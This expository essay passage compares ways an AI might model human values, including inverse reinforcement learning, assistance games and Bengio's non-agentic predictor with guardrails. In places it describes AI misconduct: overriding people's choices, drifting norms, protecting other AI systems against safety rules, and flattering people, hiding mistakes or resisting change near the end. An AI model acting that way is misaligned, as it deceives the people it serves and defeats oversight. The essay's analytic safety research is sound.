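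Byrnes suspects that an AI's pride should grow out of something it already enjoys. An AI that mainly wanted a certain person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest earns the approval. He would prefer to give it a strong dislike of being confused. He believes that his own honesty grew out of such a dislike, and that an AI with the same temperament would work out what is true and tell people, whether or not they liked it. He would then ask this AI how to protect the world from more dangerous ones. This is his favourite plan, but he expects it to fail, partly because people might not believe what the AI told them.

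The AI's values might also drift. If it wanted people to feel good and to respect their norms, it could gradually shift the norms until they allowed whatever felt best. Each step might win approval at the time. Byrnes's optimist answers that an AI with enough foresight and enough pride in its own conduct would notice the trend and object to it.

Designers could try to prevent drift by fixing certain values permanently, such as the belief that torture is bad. But the AI would keep learning, and a value fixed in terms of its early concepts might come to mean something else, or nothing. The AI would also be unable to improve morally. If designers instead let its values change, they couldn't predict what it would want after a century of new technology. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but if he had to choose, he would mostly let the values change, as they do in human societies, and trust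 the AI to protect the ones it cares about.

Much would then depend on how strong each drive was at the start. Sympathy Reward does nothing if it is too weak and overwhelms everything else if it is too strong. Byrnes infers that some range in between must work, but he can't say where it is. To find out, he plans to study why people's personalities differ. He thinks much of the variation comes from genes that make the same innate drives stronger in some people than in others, so people with known personalities might show roughly what different drive strengths do.

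## Modelling human values without sharing them

An AI that lacks human drives has to learn what people want by studying what they do and say. The usual technical starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes somebody's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers write the reward function and the system learns how to behave.

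### Inferring a preference from choices

The system needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do. Nobody chooses perfectly, so researchers often assume that people pick better options more often, but not always:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*U*(*a*))

Here P(*a*) is the probability that someone chooses option *a*, *U*(*a*) is how much they value it, and β measures how reliably they act on their values. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the option they value most. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality.

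Suppose that before his stroke the music teacher chose between tea and coffee every afternoon, and chose tea 88% of the time. The rule then gives

0.88 ÷ 0.12 = exp(β × [*U*(tea) − *U*(coffee)])

The left side is about 7.3, and its natural logarithm is about 2. So β times the difference in value is about 2, and many combinations of the two give that product.

| β | *U*(tea) − *U*(coffee) | What this would mean |
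|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | He slightly prefers tea and acts on his preferences very consistently |
| 0.2 | 10 | He strongly prefers tea but often chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −2 | He prefers coffee and tends to choose what he likes less |

These explanations predict exactly the same choices, so watching him choose between tea and coffee more times would not help an observer decide between them. Seeing him choose between other things would help a little. If he sometimes paid extra to get tea, an observer could compare his liking for tea with his liking for money, as long as he was equally consistent about both. But an observer who reversed the sign of β and of every value would still predict every choice correctly, while concluding that he prefers coffee, and might bring him the wrong drink. Supposing that people act against their own preferences is not always absurd, since a man who badly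 wants to give up smoking may still accept a cigarette 88% of the time.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π describes what the person would do in every situation, an explanation fits when *p*(*R*) = π.

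The theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π when given *R*. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π meets the condition. So even an AI that could predict the teacher's every action could not rule out any account of what he wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the data, doesn't help identify what someone values. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. The teacher might want nothing and just behave as he does. He might want, at each moment, to do exactly what he is doing. Or he might want to avoid exactly that and fail every time. The program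 for each explanation needs only a description of his behaviour and a few extra lines.

A sensible explanation of the teacher's behaviour has to reproduce that behaviour and also record where he goes wrong, which takes a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their result about reversed preferences is firmer. If a sensible explanation fits, so does one in which the teacher wants the opposite of everything and plans as badly as possible. The reversed explanation is about as simple, because it adds only two minus signs. An AI therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the teacher wants to avoid pain or to have as much of it as he can.

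### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers get around the theorem by assuming a particular planner, such as the Boltzmann rule, so they need to know how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a wrong value of β is harmless, presumably as long as its sign is right. The error scales all the inferred values but keeps their order, so researchers would still infer that the teacher prefers tea.

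Other errors can be disastrous. If a system is even slightly wrong about how steeply people discount the future, it may infer a reward function that has almost nothing to do with the real one. Suppose a reward function gives someone a bonus for entering the kitchen and takes it back, with interest, when they leave. If the interest exactly matches their discount rate, the bonus makes no difference to what they do. A system with a slightly wrong discount rate could include an enormous bonus like this in its estimate, because at that rate the later deduction cancels it. For the real person the two would not quite cancel, and what remained of a million-point bonus could outweigh everything else they cared about. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about what people's actions lead to.

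These are worst cases, and a system that knew what people plausibly want could rule out a reward function that gives kitchens a million points. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in this way, but point out that the restriction must not exclude the true one. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also found that the Boltzmann rule tolerates many more errors than the assumption that people always choose the best option, which tolerates none.

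People's mistakes can even help a system learn what they value, if the system knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two nearby rewards they prefer, so their behaviour is the same either way. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, which reveals their preference.

### Learning people's biases from data

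Since nobody has a full list of human biases, a system might learn them along with people's preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of what can go wrong when a system assumes the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. People recognise this as ordinary over-optimism. A system that attributed the delay to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft to let them enjoy writing it again.

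The researchers tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around a grid with rewards and penalties on some squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. The learning system inferred what each agent wanted. The researchers then calculated how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

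| What the system assumed or learned about the agent | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that it always chooses the best option | 67.0% |
| Assumed that it follows the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learned its biases from tasks where its goals were known | 89.5% |
| Learned biases and goals together, starting from the assumption that it plans well | 86.4% |
| Learned biases and goals together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

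The last result roughly fits the theorem. Without a starting assumption, the system learned almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted. Adding the modest assumption that the agents were fairly good at getting what they wanted raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4%. The researchers built in this assumption by first training the system on examples of good planning, and didn't have to give it any of the agents' wants.

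Learning the biases also introduced error, because a neural network models planning imprecisely. For an agent that always chose well, an exact model of its planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network that learned from known goals recovered 86.9%. The simulated agents were also much simpler than people. Each had the same bias in every task, whereas a person may be overconfident about deadlines and overcautious about money.

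### Where the missing assumptions can come from

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This is one of the better technical arguments for the reliability reading, because if those assumptions come with human drives, an agent without the drives would lack the assumptions too.

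But an assumption about people is a belief, and an agent can believe that pain is bad for people without having felt any. In the grid experiment, the researchers supplied the belief that agents plan well. It is less clear whether designers can supply enough such beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Trivial changes, such as the order of questions, can affect how people describe their own values. So there is no single set of assumptions to copy. Shared drives don't determine which assumptions to use, because the people who disagreed presumably all had those drives. People may learn from their drives that pain is bad, but much of what they assume about one another must come from their culture, which an AI can also study.

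Psychology can supply some of the details of a model of human values. An AI that has read that people tend to underestimate how long a task will take can correct for this when modelling a student it has never met. Psychologists could recognise this tendency as an error only because they assumed that students want to meet their deadlines. Human drives may have helped them make that assumption, but an AI doesn't need the same drives to use their findings.

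Language helps even more. The teacher could have settled the question about tea by saying that he liked it. In principle the theorem covers speech too, because speaking is behaviour and an observer could suppose that he always says the opposite of what he means. Something like the principle of charity rules this out. Once an AI assumes that people mostly mean what they say, a single remark can settle a question that a thousand afternoons of watching could not. People also say things that their choices don't reveal, such as that they had coffee because the tea was stewed, or that they wish they didn't smoke. Language models' success at predicting everyday norms suggests that a system can absorb many of these assumptions about how to interpret people from text, though it may also absorb something like human motives.

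The process that produces a choice is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he will. Her decision is the same in both cases, but anyone who could read the program in her head would see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. To do that, they would have to know what each part of the program represented. Byrnes faces the same problem in attaching reward to concepts that an AI has learned, and it is much further from being solved for human brains.

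The theorem therefore shows that an AI needs assumptions it can't get from behaviour, but the proof doesn't require them to come from the AI's own drives.

### Assistance games

A system can have a good estimate of what someone wants without acting on it. Designers could build it to maximise the inferred reward function, but if the estimate were wrong, the system would treat it as certain and pursue the wrong thing. Assistance games are meant to avoid this. Alan Fern and colleagues described an early version in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the idea in 2016. Stuart Russell has since argued that it could be central to controlling AI systems more capable than people.

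In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant infers what the person probably wants from what they do, and acts on that inference because the person's reward is also its own. Unlike the agents in Yoshida and Man's simulations, the assistant has no needs of its own to weigh against the person's. Because it is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to watch them, ask questions and accept corrections.

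*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in a version of the building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to place hardly any blocks, because most of those it placed early in training were wrong. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, and the person needed 158 building actions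 instead of 200.

The assistant also helped real people, who rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It had no drive for approval, but it used the correction as information about what the person wanted.

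The assistant's success depended on a realistic model of how people behave. Models that treated people as efficient reward-maximisers finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The best training partner combined some planning with imitation of real players, using recordings of only five people. Such a model is easier to make for Minecraft than for a hospital. A player building a house makes hundreds of visible choices, and each block is either right or wrong. The music teacher can make few choices, and nobody has a plan of the life he would want after the operation.

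Larger games are also hard to solve. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), finding the best combination of strategies is intractable in general, and designing learning algorithms that provably play such games optimally is an open problem.

An assistant might also serve someone's preferences by taking decisions away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person often fails to get what they want, an AI that knows what they want can do better by overriding their choices. For instance, it might remove someone from a gambling website without asking. The assistant's uncertainty about what the person wants offers some protection, but that uncertainty shrinks as the assistant learns. The remaining protection would be the person's wish to decide for themselves, and the assistant would have to infer correctly both that wish and how much it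 matters. Small changes to the reward can create similar problems. In one variant of the Minecraft experiment, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building.

### A predictor with no aims of its own

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a system that would understand people without wanting anything from them or for them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would take in data about the world, form theories to explain the data, and answer questions with probabilities. They argue that a scientific model of agents such as humans doesn't have to be an agent itself. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

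Bengio sees human drives in machines mainly as a danger. He suspects that language models, which learn by imitating human writing, also pick up people's wish to preserve themselves. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated drives could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems. Byrnes could answer that this is an argument against acquiring human drives by accident, and that he wants to choose them carefully. But Bengio and his co-authors also think that ordinary human self-preservation and moral flaws would be seriously dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities, and this warning applies to carefully chosen drives too if the choice turns out to be wrong.

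*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Before training, software would rewrite most sources as records of what somebody said. If the music teacher's daughter emails a friend that her father would hate to be kept alive, the system learns only that she wrote this on a certain day. It then has to estimate whether the statement is true, along with other possible explanations for the email, such as that she was frightened when she wrote it. This is meant to make the system explain what people say instead of imitating it.

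Nothing in the predictor would make it act. Ordinary program code would determine how its predictions were used, following rules that people could inspect. For example, if another AI proposed to change a patient's medication, the code would get the probability of a specified harm from the predictor and block the change if it was too high. Training would never reward the predictor for what happened after someone used its predictions, so it would have no incentive to steer events.

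The 2026 paper proves a limit on how often training could produce a dangerous predictor anyway:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Training gradually reduces the predictor's errors, and at each level of error some share of the possible predictors is dangerous. *R* is the largest such share before training favours some predictors over others, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors argue that *R* is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many questions, which would hardly ever happen by chance, and that *C* is small because nothing in training favours such a pattern. This reasoning is plausible, but the guarantee depends on both numbers, and no one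 has measured either for a real system.

The proof also doesn't cover mistakes made without any hidden aim. For example, the predictor may label a hazard safe because the data contain too little about it. The step that turns sources into records of what people said exists only as a list of requirements. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt whether the approach would be as solid in practice and whether it could be ready before more dangerous systems are.

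Values are particularly difficult for this design. It would treat "torture is wrong" as something that people have said, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that it would converge on moral truth. That is enough for predicting what people will approve of. But someone must specify what counts as harm for the program that checks for it, and Bengio and colleagues (2025) concede that it appears impossible to define right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. Designers could avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether the people affected would object if they understood what was about to happen. The answer would be a prediction about people, though one that is hard to check, as it is for the music teacher.

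According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that designers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its guarantees. They would have to choose its goals, and that choice would matter much more than it does for a system that only answers questions.

### What researchers mean by values

These designs all need something to represent what people value, such as a reward function or a list of harms. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have given this too little thought. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024, and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

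The exact figures are uncertain. Pairs of readers agreed only 75% of the time about whether a paper defined values, which is modest after allowing for agreement by chance. The sample also came from papers that cite four well-known works, mostly on training AI with human feedback. Such training usually asks people which of two answers they prefer, so researchers who use it were always likely to treat values as preferences.

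Even so, the criticism identifies a real weakness in neutral modelling as researchers have practised it. A number may be enough to describe the teacher's preference for tea over coffee, which he probably wouldn't defend if someone disagreed. His wish not to burden his daughter is different. He might have reasons for it, think that others should feel the same, and change his mind if she told him that she wanted to look after him. A model that recorded only how strongly he preferred one outcome to another would miss all this and might predict his answer wrongly when circumstances changed. But an AI that learns from letters and conversations can also learn people's reasons, so the criticism applies more to what researchers have chosen to model than to what an outsider can model.

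The designers of an AI with brain-like motivation would have to choose its human-like drives and how strong to make them. The AI would then form its own values without anyone having to define them, but the designers' choices would already have settled many questions about values, perhaps without the designers noticing.

### How the two strategies compare

In ordinary situations, neutral modelling is probably at least as accurate as modelling based on shared motivation. A neutral AI can draw on evidence about millions of people, and it doesn't have to set aside feelings of its own to recognise someone else's. Brain-like motivation would supply some of the assumptions that the theorem requires. For example, an AI that disliked pain would be unlikely to conclude that people seek it out. But a designer can state that assumption directly, and drives alone won't supply the many finer assumptions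 that differ between cultures. Byrnes's plan to have programmers label the AI's concepts of emotions would also rely partly on a model built from outside.

The case for brain-like motivation is stronger in unfamiliar situations. An AI with something like embarrassment might immediately dislike the implant that sometimes says a private thought aloud, and expect the teacher to dislike it too. A neutral model would have to reason from related cases, such as people's horror at having a diary read out. Nobody has compared the two approaches, and an AI whose embarrassment differed slightly from the human kind could be wrong about the implant and just as confident.

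In neutral designs, an uncertain assistant can also check with the person, and the predictor's guardrail can withhold a risky answer. This works only if the system recognises when it doesn't know enough. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what someone wants can lead a system to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

The two strategies also differ in which harms they would lead an AI to notice. A guardrail would work like a checklist for the nurse who forgot the teacher's door. The AI would check for harm before every action, but only for the kinds that someone had specified. An AI that found people's feelings rewarding or painful in themselves would have a reason to notice other kinds too.

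If a neutral predictor goes wrong, the immediate result is bad advice, which people can ignore or correct if they spot the error in time. A mistaken assistant could do more damage because it acts, especially once it is confident enough to stop asking first. Both would also be useful to a swindler, since an accurate model of what people fear and want makes them easier to exploit. A predictor with its guardrail removed would have no motive of its own to refuse such uses.

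The main reason to want a brain-like AI is that it might object. If its outside controls failed, it could still care about the people it dealt with. But if its drives were wrong, its own wants would conflict with theirs. It might flatter people, hide its mistakes to keep their approval, or resist attempts to change it, and a capable system could keep this up for years. Its worst failures would therefore probably be harder to reverse than a predictor's, but with a predictor, much more would depend on the honesty and judgement of whoever controlled it.
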